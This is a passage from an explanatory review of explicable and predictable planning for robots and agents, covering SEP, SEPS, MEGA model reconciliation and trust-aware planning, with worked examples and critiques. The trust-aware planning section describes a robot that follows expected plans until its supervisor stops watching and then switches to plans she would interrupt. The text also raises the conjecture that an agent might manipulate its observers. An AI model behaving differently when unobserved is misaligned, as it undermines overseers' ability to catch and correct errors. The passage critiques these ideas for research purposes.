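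An agent can be predictable to friends but not to adversaries who see the same behaviour, if the friends know something the adversaries don't. For example, a guard robot could choose its route at random each night and send it to the staff. The staff would know where the robot was going, but an intruder who had watched it for a year would still have to guess. The robot's behaviour has high entropy but low divergence from what the staff expect. Explicability can therefore be limited to chosen observers, whereas low entropy makes the robot predictable to anyone who records its behaviour.

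### How strong is the evidence for each problem?

Experiments support the claims about copied mistakes, inactivity and exploitable habits, but mostly in simulation. Only the driving study used real people's expectations, and it trained its agents on answers from just 14 people. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' experiments with robots and cars also show that a strong preference for low entropy can reduce task reward, but they cover only a few tasks, and the roundabout result is noisy.

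The mathematics implies the copying of uncertainty, the collapse onto one expected course and the cancelling of the noise bonus. These results hold exactly for an agent that optimises the stated objective, but only approximately for one that uses a learned surrogate. The attraction to noise is an untested prediction about particular implementations.

The claim that an agent would manipulate the people who watch it is still conjecture. The reasoning is sound for an agent that plans over a long period and earns reward from an observer who learns. Most current methods avoid this problem by treating the observer as fixed, but researchers who want agents to adapt to changing expectations would have to drop that assumption.

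## How can an agent be kept from giving up too much reward or safety?

When an agent plans for a weighted sum of task reward and predictability, only the weight keeps it from pursuing one alone. Designers have had to find that weight by trial and error. Hanni and colleagues attribute this to a difference in scale, since task reward is in whatever points the designer chose and the entropy terms are in nats. Designers are more likely to know how much loss they can accept, for example that a delivery may take up to a tenth longer. They can state this limit as a constraint, so that the agent behaves as predictably as it can while keeping its return above a floor.

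### What a weighted sum can miss

A constraint can also select behaviour that no weight would. Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies, with invented scores for return and for how expected the behaviour is. The last three columns give return plus $\lambda$ times expectedness.

| Policy | Return | Expectedness | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
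| Efficient | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 5.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Familiar | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The compromise beats the efficient policy only when $\lambda$ is above 1.125 and beats the familiar one only when $\lambda$ is below 0.917, so no weight makes the agent choose the compromise. The agent's return also drops from 10 to 0 as $\lambda$ passes 1, so a small error in the weight can determine whether the agent does the task at all. If the designer instead asks for the most expected policy with a return of at least 5, the agent chooses the compromise.

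An agent that is allowed to randomise can do better still on average. If it tosses a coin before each run to choose between the efficient policy and the familiar one, it averages 5 on both scores, which meets the floor and beats the compromise on expectedness. With odds of 55 to 45 in favour of the efficient policy, it averages 5.5 on reward and 4.5 on expectedness, which is at least as good as the compromise on both. But each run still returns either 10 or nothing, so the average does not help someone waiting for a delivery.

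When random policies are acceptable and predictability is scored by KL divergence, a floor on average return mostly makes it easier for the designer to state what they want. The delivery robot earns 10 on its short route and 8 on the familiar one, which its observer expects it to take nine times in ten. If its average return must be at least 9, the policy with the lowest divergence takes each route half the time. Giving the divergence a weight of 0.91 produces the same policy, but the designer would have to find that number.

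An agent with a floor on return will give up any amount of return above the floor for even a tiny gain in expectedness. If the floor is 5, it would choose a policy with a return of 5.1 and an expectedness of 4.01 over one with a return of 9.9 and an expectedness of 4. A weighted sum would avoid this at any reasonable weight, so a designer might want to combine a floor with a small weight on return.

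### A floor on return from every state

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) applies a floor to an agent that knows both its own model and the observer's. In their example, a robot hands a box to a person who expects it in a spot near her, beside a cup. The robot can put the box there if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock, and she may not be able to see from her seat whether the cup is full.

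Let $V_A^\pi(s)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the agent's model, $V_A^*(s)$ the best possible return from there, and $V_H^\pi(s)$ the return of $\pi$ in the observer's model. Safe Explicable Planning (SEP) looks for the deterministic policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; V_H^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_A^\pi(s) \ge \delta\, V_A^*(s) \;\text{ for every state } s.$$

The designer chooses $\delta$, which is above 0 and at most 1. At $\delta = 0.9$, the agent must keep at least 90% of the best return. Because this floor is a fraction of the best return, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies it permits. Explicability here is the policy's return in the observer's model, which assumes that she expects a policy more when its return in her model is higher.

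The floor applies from every state because the agent may start in any of them, and so that the guarantee still holds partway through a run. SEP considers only deterministic policies, so an agent cannot meet the floor by choosing at random between a good policy and a useless one.

With this floor, there may be no single best policy. Suppose a robot in a far room always leaves through a near room, and the observer would like a detour in each. A robot that starts in the far room would make both detours, and the floor may allow only one. The policy with the near-room detour is then better from the near room, but the policy with the far-room detour may be better from the far room. SEP therefore looks for the Pareto set, which contains every permitted policy that no other permitted policy *dominates*. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in the observer's model from every state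 and better from at least one.

Standard methods for planning under constraints don't solve this problem. A common one uses linear programming to choose how often the agent takes each action in each state. Those frequencies depend on the dynamics, so the same policy produces different frequencies in the agent's model and the observer's. A linear program has no simple way to require that both sets of frequencies come from the same policy.

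### Three ways to shorten the search

Hanni and colleagues search the policies directly, and begin by discarding actions that no permitted policy could use. If $Q_A^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, they keep $a$ only when

$$Q_A^*(s,a) \ge \delta \max_{a'} Q_A^*(s,a').$$

If the best action is worth 94 and $\delta$ is 0.95, an action worth 89 must be removed, because even optimal behaviour afterwards could not raise the return to the floor of $0.95 \times 94 = 89.3$. This step never removes a policy that meets the floor, but it leaves some that do not, since several small losses can add up to a large one. An earlier method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib replaces $\delta$ with $1-(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, which is 0.9995 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.95$. Every combination of the remaining actions then meets the floor, but the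 stricter test can also remove policies that would have met it.

The exact search starts from the agent's best policy and changes one action at a time, always to an action that is no better in the agent's model. It abandons a branch as soon as the return from any state falls below the floor, and keeps a list of the policies that no other policy dominates in the observer's model.

Hanni and colleagues prove that this search finds the whole Pareto set. In any permitted policy that differs from the agent's best policy, at least one action can be changed back to the agent's best action without lowering the return from any state. If every such change lowered the return, the agent's best policy would be worse than the original policy, which is impossible. Repeating the step leads back to the best policy, and every policy on the way meets the floor because the return never falls. The search follows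 the same path in reverse, so it must reach the original policy.

The greedy search also starts from the agent's best policy, but it keeps only one candidate. It accepts a new action if that action is at least as good in the observer's model and the policy still meets the floor, and it stops when a full pass changes nothing. The paper states that the result always belongs to the Pareto set. The proof in the full version, *Safe Explicable Planning* (2023), assumes that if a better permitted policy exists, some single permitted change would be an improvement, which overlooks changes that are permitted only when made together.

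A house with two rooms gives a counterexample. A robot wants to get outside, and the floor is 90%.

- From the hall, it can leave by the front door for a return of 10, or take a passage to the kitchen. The observer thinks the passage leads straight outside. She values leaving that way at 10 and leaving by the front door at 5.
- From the kitchen, it can go back to the hall, or leave by a side door for a return of 9.5. She thinks the side door only leads round to the hall, at a cost of 1.

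The robot's best policy is to use the front door, going through the hall if it starts in the kitchen, and the human values this at 5 from either room. If the robot changed its action in both rooms, it would earn 9.5 from either room, and she would value the policy at 10 from the hall and 9 from the kitchen. The greedy search doesn't find this policy because it rejects each change on its own. Changing only the hall action makes the robot walk back and forth between the two rooms forever, which takes the policy below the floor. Changing only the kitchen action makes the policy look worse to her, because she sees a needless walk round to the hall. The search therefore keeps the original policy. It is still safe, because it never accepts a policy below the floor, but its result may be less explicable than promised.

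### Cliffs and a wumpus

Two of the simulated worlds are grids with a cliff along one edge. The agent cannot slip, although one move in ten leaves it where it was. The observer thinks the agent may veer sideways and that the ground near the edge is harder to cross. The best path runs along the edge, but she expects the agent to stay as far from it as possible.

In the smaller grid, the path along the edge returns 94 and the longest detour returns 90, ignoring discounting. Hanni and colleagues suggest the ratio of these returns, $90/94 \approx 0.957$, as a value for the bound, which the designer can then adjust. If each failed move also loses a point, for example, the expected returns are about 93.3 and 88.9. Their ratio is 0.952, so the designer would have to lower the bound from 0.957 to allow the detour as intended.

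In the larger grid, which is 100 squares long and has a goal worth 1,000, the agent with $\delta = 0.95$ moved away from the edge but stayed closer to it than she expected. Discounting probably explains this. Without it, the longest detour would keep more than 99% of the return, because it adds only four moves to about 100. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, the detour would keep just under 95%, because each extra move reduces the value of the goal. A designer who thinks of $\delta$ as a limit on wasted moves could therefore set a much tighter limit than intended.

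The third world is a cave with a monster, the wumpus, that always moves towards the agent. The agent gets 30 for each of two coins, 100 for reaching the exit and −100 for meeting the wumpus, which ends the game. The observer thinks the agent's moves are unreliable, so going near the wumpus looks risky to her. The agent's best policy collects both coins but passes close to the wumpus, whereas she expects it to collect one coin and stay away. At $\delta = 0.90$, the chosen policy took a longer path, collected both coins and mostly kept away from the wumpus.

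The floor largely explains why the agent collected the second coin, since giving up a coin would lose 19% of the 160 that both coins and the exit are worth together. The agent's distance from the wumpus is weaker evidence for the method, because the exact search returned 197 policies and Hanni and colleagues picked the one that stayed farthest away on average. The greedy search, which made no such selection, also kept its distance for most of the run.

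The next table compares the two searches, both after discarding actions. Times are in minutes on a laptop.

| World | $\delta$ | Policies checked, exact | Time | Size of Pareto set | Policies checked, greedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
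| Small cliff | 0.85 | 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Wumpus | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

The small cliff world has only 16 squares where the agent must choose an action, but these allow 4.3 billion policies. Checking them all at the speed of the exact search would take about five years. Discarding actions helped most in the wumpus world, where it cut the exact search from about 24,000 policies and six hours to 729 policies and 42 minutes. In the small cliff world at $\delta = 0.85$, it cut the time by only about a tenth.

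The researchers could handle the two larger worlds only by grouping similar states and making the agent act the same way throughout each group. In the wumpus world, they reduced 2,116 states to 15 groups. The guarantees then hold only if a sensible policy would treat the states in a group alike. Hanni and colleagues concede that complex tasks still have too many policies to search.

### The napkin and the vase

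The researchers also ran SEP on a physical robot that fetches a napkin for someone at a table. She expects the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water is in the way. The robot's best plan is to put the napkin next to the vase, farther from her. At $\delta = 0.85$, it drove round to her side and put the napkin beside the plate. At $\delta = 0.80$, it moved the vase out of the way and then reached across.

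Both plans put the napkin where she expected it, but they differ in safety. In the robot's model in *Safe Explicable Planning*, an attempt to move the vase succeeds 90% of the time, does nothing 5% of the time and tips the vase over 5% of the time, so the looser bound let the robot accept about a 5% chance of a spill. It's not clear that accepting this risk made the plan any more explicable. The observer's model gives no extra credit for moving the vase instead of the robot, and the greedy search accepts changes that look only equally good to her. The trial had no human observer, and the researchers specified what the user would expect. It therefore shows that the method runs on a real robot, but not that a person would find the result more natural.

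### Does low return mean danger?

SEP has no separate measure of safety. Hanni and colleagues explicitly assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return, and that a minimum return therefore excludes it. This assumption holds in the cliff worlds, where a fall reduces the return far more than any detour does.

A floor on average return can forbid safe behaviour and permit dangerous behaviour. In the small cliff world, the floor is 89.3 at $\delta = 0.95$. It forbids a harmless walk with five extra steps, which returns 89. It would permit a route that is as short as the best one but carries a one-in-fifty chance of falling, because that route would return about 90 on average. Both failures occur because the average return counts a small chance of disaster and a few wasted steps as the same kind of loss.

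The risk the floor allows also depends on the size of the penalty. The napkin robot earns 10 for placing the napkin and loses 10 for tipping the vase, so at $\delta = 0.80$ the floor would allow up to a 10% chance of a spill if nothing else reduced the return. With a penalty of 100, it would allow less than 2%. A designer who uses SEP for safety therefore relies on the penalty, which is again a number on an arbitrary scale. Hanni and colleagues plan to study other criteria, such as limits on the worst case.

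### What if the best return is negative?

The floor also fails when the best return is negative. Suppose a robot loses one point per step, gets no reward for arriving, and is ten steps from its goal. Its best return is −10, but at $\delta = 0.9$ the floor is $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$, so not even the optimal policy meets it. The first step of the search would discard every action in that state. Since the floor must hold from every state, one state with a negative best value makes the whole problem unsolvable.

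Tasks that only count costs are common in planning, so this is a practical restriction. The worlds in the experiments avoid it with large rewards for reaching the goal. Adding a constant to every reward would also make the values positive, but it changes what $\delta$ means. If the best return is 94, a bound of 0.9 allows a loss of 9.4 points. If a constant raises every return by 900, the same bound allows a loss of 99.4, enough to permit almost anything short of a fall. A simple repair is to state the allowance in points:

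$$V_A^\pi(s) \ge V_A^*(s) - \varepsilon.$$

The agent's best policy always satisfies this version of the constraint, and adding the same constant to every policy's return does not change which policies satisfy it. However, the designer has to know how much a point of reward matters, and must change $\varepsilon$ if the rewards are rescaled.

### Separate limits for return and safety

Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS), the later method by Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, drops the assumption that return measures safety. The designer supplies a safety cost $c$ alongside the task reward $r_A$ and sets a limit on each. The agent then maximises the surrogate reward $u_H$, the learned score for how expected each action is:

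$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t u_H \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t r_A \ge d_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t c \le d_1.$$

All three averages use the true dynamics. Because $d_0$ is a number of points, negative returns cause no difficulty.

Hanni and colleagues motivate the two limits with the example of a car joining a motorway. The car saves energy by waiting for a wide gap, but its passenger expects it to merge as fast as it can. If the car only had to keep a minimum distance from other cars, it could still accelerate and brake hard to squeeze into small gaps. If it also had to meet a limit on return, it might speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap appeared. A simpler formulation would limit the safety cost and maximise return plus $\lambda$ times explicability, but then a gain in explicability could make up for failing the task.

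SEPS also leaves out the two entropy terms that Explicable Policy Search adds to the surrogate, because they would need their own weights. Without them, SEPS maximises likelihood instead of minimising KL divergence, so it favours the single course of action the observer most expects.

To find a policy, SEPS adapts Constrained Policy Optimization, an existing algorithm for learning under constraints. Each round has three steps:

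1. The agent runs its policy and estimates how a small change would affect the surrogate reward, the task return and the safety cost.
2. If the policy meets both limits, the program makes the change that raises the surrogate most without breaking either limit, and keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. If the policy breaks a limit, the program ignores the surrogate and makes the change that reduces the violation fastest.

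The original algorithm's exact formula for step 2 handled only one limit. Hanni and colleagues derived an exact formula for two limits, one on return and one on cost, which covers the cases where either, both or neither affects the answer. A general-purpose solver was too slow to be practical.

One advantage of this design is that the limits do not depend on the observer. If the surrogate is wrong, the agent may behave less explicably than it could, but the designer's own reward and cost still determine what it is allowed to do.

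### Hazards, buttons and a glass

In the first test, PointGoal, a simulated robot must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user doesn't know about the hazards and thinks some boxes in the way are fragile. The researchers compared SEPS with an agent trained only on the task reward, one trained only on the user's expectations, and Explicable Policy Search with $\lambda = 2$, the best weight they found.

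The reward-only agent took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. The expectation-only agent and Explicable Policy Search avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards, a predictable inherited error. SEPS avoided both the boxes and the hazards. But only SEPS had information about the safety cost, so the test shows that the agent needs a safety constraint, not that SEPS is the best way to impose one.

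Hanni and colleagues also report that SEPS did better than the three comparison agents on both the task reward and the surrogate. The constraints can't explain this, because an agent trained only on task reward should earn at least as much of it as an agent that also has other objectives, and the same holds for the surrogate. The comparison agents used proximal policy optimisation, so either that algorithm didn't reach the best policy or the difference between the algorithms affected the results.

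PointButton gives a fairer comparison because every agent had the same safety constraint and used Constrained Policy Optimization. The robot must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles called gremlins. It can press two buttons on the way, and the user expects it to press both.

| Method | What it did | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations only, with safety limit | Pressed both buttons, then went to the goal | Poor |
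| Task reward and expectations added ($\lambda = 3$), with safety limit | Pressed the nearer button and wandered | Poor |
| SEPS, with return of at least 0 and cost of at most 2.5 | Pressed the nearer button, then went to the goal | Close to what the task required |

All three avoided the gremlins. SEPS met only half of the user's expectation because going to the second button would have lost too much return. A floor on return should work this way, and the designer could set it without experiment because a floor of 0 means that the robot may stray from its path only as long as its rewards outweigh its penalties. The case against the weighted sum is weaker because the comparison used only one weight, and another might have stopped the wandering.

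An earlier version of the study averaged three training runs per method, which is very few for reinforcement learning. In a revised version, Hanni and colleagues used eight and reached the same conclusions.

The last test used a real robot arm that passed cups to a person at a table. The person expected the cup to be placed nearby, but a glass stood in the way. The agent that followed expectations alone reached straight across and knocked over the glass, which the researchers had replaced with an empty plastic bottle. The agent that followed the task reward alone set the cup down beside the glass, away from the person. The agent that used the weighted sum lifted the glass aside before delivering the cup. SEPS gently pushed the glass aside, which took fewer movements than lifting it.

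Hanni and colleagues consider the push the better solution because it is equally explicable and more efficient. Someone sitting opposite a robot arm as it pushes a full glass might disagree, but the study had no participants. In all three tests, the researchers wrote the surrogate reward themselves instead of learning it from people's answers, so the tests show how SEPS behaves when it has a correct account of the user's expectations. A learned surrogate would be less accurate. In the revised text, they leave a study with people to future work.

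### Is it the same problem as before?

SEPS looks like Safe Explicable Planning with a learned surrogate replacing the known model of the observer. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but list "critical differences", including the separate safety cost and the use of true dynamics in the objective. The two objectives rank trajectories in the same order if the observer is noisily rational and knows the dynamics of a deterministic task, but they can favour opposite actions if the observer is wrong about the dynamics.

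In the earlier drone example, the route through the gap returns 12, or 0 if a gust hits, and the sheltered route returns 8. Gusts hit half the time, but the observer thinks they hit one time in twenty. If the agent's floor is 5.6, both routes are allowed.

- Under SEP, the gap is worth $0.95 \times 12 = 11.4$ in her model and the sheltered route 8, so the drone takes the gap.
- Under SEPS, the drone's score includes her surprise at the real gusts. If her $\beta$ is 0.2, she expects the gap with probability 0.66, which gives it a log-probability of −0.41. The gusts lower this by 1.52 on average, to −1.93. The sheltered route scores −1.09, so the drone takes that.

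SEPS does better here by any standard, since the gap is actually worth only 6. With $\beta = 1$, both methods would choose the gap.

SEP's floor also applies from every state, whereas SEPS limits an average over starting states and runs. If a robot can start in any of ten rooms and could earn 10 from each, a required average of 9 would let it earn 10 from nine rooms and nothing from the tenth. SEPS also allows random policies. With the three policies at the start of this section and a floor of 5, the best solution is the compromise under SEP, but the coin toss between the two extremes under SEPS.

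The safety cost is an average too, so a limit of 2.5 permits a run with a cost of 25 if nine others have a cost of zero. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may therefore break stricter limits, such as one on each trajectory, both during and after training. They suggest *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions as they come up. They also warn that there may be no policy that meets both limits. The designer can then lower the required return, but how far remains an open question. SEP doesn't have this problem when its values are positive, because the agent's best policy always passes.

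### Safety that people can see

Recent work on robots built around foundation models (large models trained on broad data) treats predictability as part of safety. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes physical limits on movement, limits on which decisions are appropriate, and "human-centered safety", which includes whether people find the robot predictable. It notes that a robot can satisfy the first two and still seem unsafe because it does something people didn't expect. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) also separates feeling safe from being safe, and observes that developers train most such robots for task performance, not for how people perceive them.

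On that view, SEPS limits only one part of safety, the physical cost. It then makes the robot as predictable as the limits allow, which may not be very predictable. A designer who cares most about not startling people could instead maximise return subject to a minimum level of explicability. In the example with three policies, a minimum expectedness of 4 would again select the compromise. The minimum would be hard to choose, though, because it would be in the same unfamiliar units that made $\lambda$ hard to set.

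Either way, someone has to specify the safety cost. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) describe PreSa, a method that learns a safe policy from human feedback without first learning a separate reward and cost. In simulated control tasks, with both real and synthetic feedback, it learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed methods that were given the true reward and cost. PreSa does not address human expectations, but it could spare designers some of the work of specifying what is dangerous. The feedback would have to come from people who know the dangers, because the user in PointGoal, who did not know the hazards existed, would have marked a drive straight through them as safe.

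## Should the agent meet expectations or change them?

Methods that adjust an agent's behaviour to match a person's expectation usually treat that expectation as fixed, even when it rests on a mistake that one sentence could correct. If someone expects a drone to fly straight because she doesn't know about the wind, the drone can take a less efficient path that looks more familiar to her, or it can tell her about the wind. In *model reconciliation*, the agent corrects her beliefs by telling her enough about its own model that she would expect the plan it prefers.

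Let $M_H$ be the person's model and $E$ a set of corrections that each change one detail of it to match the agent's model. $E$ explains a plan if the plan has the lowest cost of any in the corrected model, $M_H + E$. Sending the agent's whole model would always work, but the person would have to read all of it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes how the original method kept explanations short. It searched from the person's model towards the agent's until it found a model in which the person and the agent agreed about the plan.

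That method chose the plan before looking for an explanation. But the agent's best plan may need a long explanation when a slightly worse one needs hardly any. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, introduced a planner called MEGA that chooses the two together. It minimises

$$|E| + \alpha\,[\,C_A(\pi) - C_A(\pi_A^*)\,],$$

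where $|E|$ is the number of corrections and the bracket is the extra cost of plan $\pi$ over the agent's best plan, both reckoned in the agent's model. The agent must be able to carry out $\pi$, and $\pi$ must be the best plan in the person's corrected model. A higher $\alpha$ keeps the agent closer to its own best plan and makes it explain more, so $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction to the trade-off weight $\lambda$.

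MEGA searches in four steps:

1. It starts with the person's model and no explanation.
2. It finds the best plan in that model and scores it. If several plans tie, it uses the one that is cheapest for the agent.
3. It makes each possible single correction, either removing a false belief or adding a missing fact, and scores the resulting models in the same way, taking those with the fewest corrections first.
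4. It stops at the first model whose best plan is also the agent's best plan, and returns the plan and explanation with the lowest score so far.

The search can safely stop there because the extra cost is already zero, and further corrections would only lengthen the explanation. The same search works for every value of $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ affects only the scores.

### A robot in a collapsed building

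Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated MEGA on a robot that explores a damaged building for a commander outside, who still has the old map. Rubble blocks the route she expects the robot to take. The robot could instead take a new route through two passages that the collapse opened, or clear the rubble from another corridor and go through there. Suppose, with invented costs, that the expected route would cost 8 if it were open, the new route costs 10, and the corridor costs 14, including the clearing. Suppose also that the commander already knows about the rubble in the corridor.

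| What the robot tells her | Route she then expects | Extra cost to the robot | Score at $\alpha = 0.25$ | Score at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Her original route | Impossible | – | – |
| Her route is blocked (1 correction) | Corridor | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Two passages have opened (2 corrections) | Her original route | Impossible | – | – |
| All of this (3 corrections) | New route | 0 | 3 | 3 |

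Telling her only about the new passages doesn't help, because her original route still looks shorter. The robot clears the corridor when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and takes the new route when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

The single correction is true, but it leaves the commander believing that the corridor is the best route when the robot knows a better one. She also doesn't learn about two passages that a rescue team might need. MEGA accounts for how many facts the robot communicates but not how useful they are to her, so a designer would have to add anything she needs to know for her own work.

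The search can also be slow, because every model it visits is a new planning problem and ten differences allow up to 1,024 models. A faster version of Chakraborti and colleagues' program, which checks only one best plan per model and can miss solutions, took 19 seconds on one bartending problem with two differences and 93 minutes with ten. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) instead translates the whole task into a classical planning problem, which is considerably quicker to solve. This approach also lets the agent's actions inform the person. For example, the rescue robot could turn its camera towards a new passage as it drove by.

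### When people ask for an explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander in a mock search. Each person saw 12 plans, drawn on a map that might differ from the robot's, and judged whether each was the best possible. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Some plans were best for the robot, some were best on the participant's map, and some were "balanced" plans that needed only a short explanation.

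| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the participant's map | None | 16 |

On these averages, MEGA would choose the participant's plan for $\alpha$ below 0.13, the robot's best plan for $\alpha$ above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between. The calculation is rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

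People asked for an explanation of the robot's best plan and of the balanced plan about equally often, roughly 75% to 80% of the time. The balanced plan saved the robot some communication, but it looked just as odd until the robot explained it. People also asked about almost a third of the plans that were already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the scoring made participants cautious, and that people are not perfect planners. If so, a plan can follow from someone's model and still surprise her because she hasn't worked it out.

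These rates are imprecise because they come from only two maps, with 13 responses to expected plans and 12 to balanced ones. The participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much readier to ask for explanations than the other, which suggests that a robot should learn a separate $\alpha$ for each person. The experiment recorded when people wanted explanations but did not test whether an explanation helped them anticipate the robot's next plan.

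An explanation can remain useful long after it is given. A delivery robot that takes its familiar route to avoid surprising a resident gives up 2 points of return on every trip. If it tells her about the short route once and she remembers, it can use that route from then on. Over 100 trips, that one message would avoid a loss of 200 points.

### Earning trust and then using it

A robot can also change what people accept by building trust. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that carries out a series of tasks for a supervisor, who decides before each task whether to watch. If she watches and sees something unexpected, she may stop the robot, which then fails the task. The more she trusts it, the less often she watches and the less readily she intervenes.

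For each task, the robot chooses between the plan she expects and its own best plan, which is cheaper. In the experiments, her trust has four levels and changes according to these rules:

- If the robot follows the expected plan, her trust rises one level.
- If it follows its best plan while she isn't watching, her trust also rises, because all she learns is that it reached the goal.
- If it follows its best plan while she is watching, her trust falls one level. (The general version of the model makes a fall less likely when the plan is less surprising.)

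The robot treats the trust levels as the states of an MDP and looks for the choice at each level that minimises its long-run discounted cost. In one of the study's tasks, the expected plan costs 12 and the best plan 6. Suppose that an interrupted attempt costs 23, including a penalty for failing. If the supervisor watches with probability $w$, the best plan has an average cost of

$$6(1-w) + 23w = 6 + 17w,$$

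which is below 12 only when $w$ is less than 0.35. From the behaviour of their participants, Zahedi and colleagues estimated watching rates of 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 from the lowest trust level to the highest. With these numbers, the best plan is worthwhile only at the highest level, even before counting the trust it might lose. With the costs in the study, the usual solution was to follow expectations at the two lower levels and use the best plan at the two higher ones.

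Seventy-nine people, mostly students, supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if it failed unwatched. They rated their trust after every round. By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the plans at random and 0.39 for one that always used its best plan. Trust grew somewhat faster with a robot that always did what people expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

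The robot that always met expectations had an average total cost of 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot. Most of this gap comes from one task, in which the expected plan cost 500 and the best plan 19. In the other three tasks, the expected plan cost only 2 to 9 more than the best one. The task with the 500-cost plan belonged to the highest trust level, so a robot that had won people's trust by meeting expectations had to keep using that plan. Six such rounds would account for 3,000 of the 3,170. The reported standard deviation, 4,045, is also larger than ten rounds at these costs could produce, so the exact figures are doubtful. The study supports the idea that trust-aware planning saves a lot when meeting expectations has an extremely high cost, but it gives little indication of the savings in ordinary tasks.

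### Is this a sound investment?

A supervisor wastes time watching a robot that works correctly, and she can do harm by stopping a good plan she doesn't understand. If the robot first shows that it can do the job in a way she recognises, it seems reasonable for her to allow it more freedom later, as a manager might with a new employee. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, and under that assumption nothing goes wrong when she isn't watching.

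The objection is that the supervisor's trust rests on behaviour the robot is set to abandon. She has seen it follow the plans she expects, which is poor evidence of the plans it will follow once she stops watching. In this model, the robot's best plan increases her trust only when she doesn't see it. The rules above and the estimated watching rates imply that a robot using the study's policy indefinitely would follow its best plan on about 85% of tasks. She would not see this on 57% of all tasks and would see it on 28%, losing trust each time she did. She would see fewer of the robot's plans without ever coming to accept them.

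Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that complete trust is acceptable only because they assume a correct model. If the model might be wrong, they suggest that the robot should account for the chance of failing unwatched, with a large penalty, so that it doesn't seek more trust than is warranted. In the example, the best plan saves about 2 points at the highest trust level. If there is a 2% chance that the robot's map is wrong, and an unwatched failure carries a penalty of 200, the expected loss is $0.77 \times 0.02 \times 200 \approx 3.1$, more than the saving. But the robot needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and a supervisor is most useful for catching errors that the robot hasn't allowed for.

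People can become too trusting. In Dragan and Srinivasa's familiarisation study, half the participants ended up standing too close to the robot HERB. The researchers suggested that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it would keep people cautious.

However, users who trust an agent more do not always supervise it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, gained experience, they more often let it act without approving each step. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when needed. The figures do not measure how many mistakes users missed. Automated checks can do some of the supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*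 (2026) reports that one such check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. But it looks for risky actions, and a safe action can still differ from what the user expected.

Building trust in this way seems justified if someone has independently checked the robot's model and the supervisor would accept its later plans if she saw them. Explaining those plans is a direct way to find out whether she would. Zahedi and colleagues allow an explained plan to count as an expected one, but they treat every task as separate, so what the supervisor learns from an explanation doesn't carry over to the next task. Their model therefore probably understates the value of explanation relative to waiting until she stops watching.

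### What people learn from watching

If the agent neither adapts nor explains, people have to learn its habits by observation. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, watching the robot HERB helped people more in some situations than in others. After watching its more natural style of motion, people correctly identified 84% of its movements when the bottle was in a position shown in the videos. For new positions at the edge of the table, they did no better than before watching. Yet they rated their confidence in predicting the robot at 5.76 out of 7.

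People also generalise from an AI system's successes and failures. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their beliefs about where else a system would succeed after seeing it get a question right or wrong. These generalisations followed consistent patterns but did not match the language models' actual strengths well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on the wrong questions. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that people who watched agents learning by trial and error explained the behaviour in terms of goals and deliberate strategies that the agents may not have had.

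An agent is easier to predict when it follows a simple rule. Jha and colleagues gave their prediction program 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, such as patrolling anticlockwise, and then placed the same agent in a different environment. The program still predicted the agent's next ten actions accurately. A planner that works out a new course of action for each situation has no short script for such a program to infer.

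### What behaviour cannot reveal

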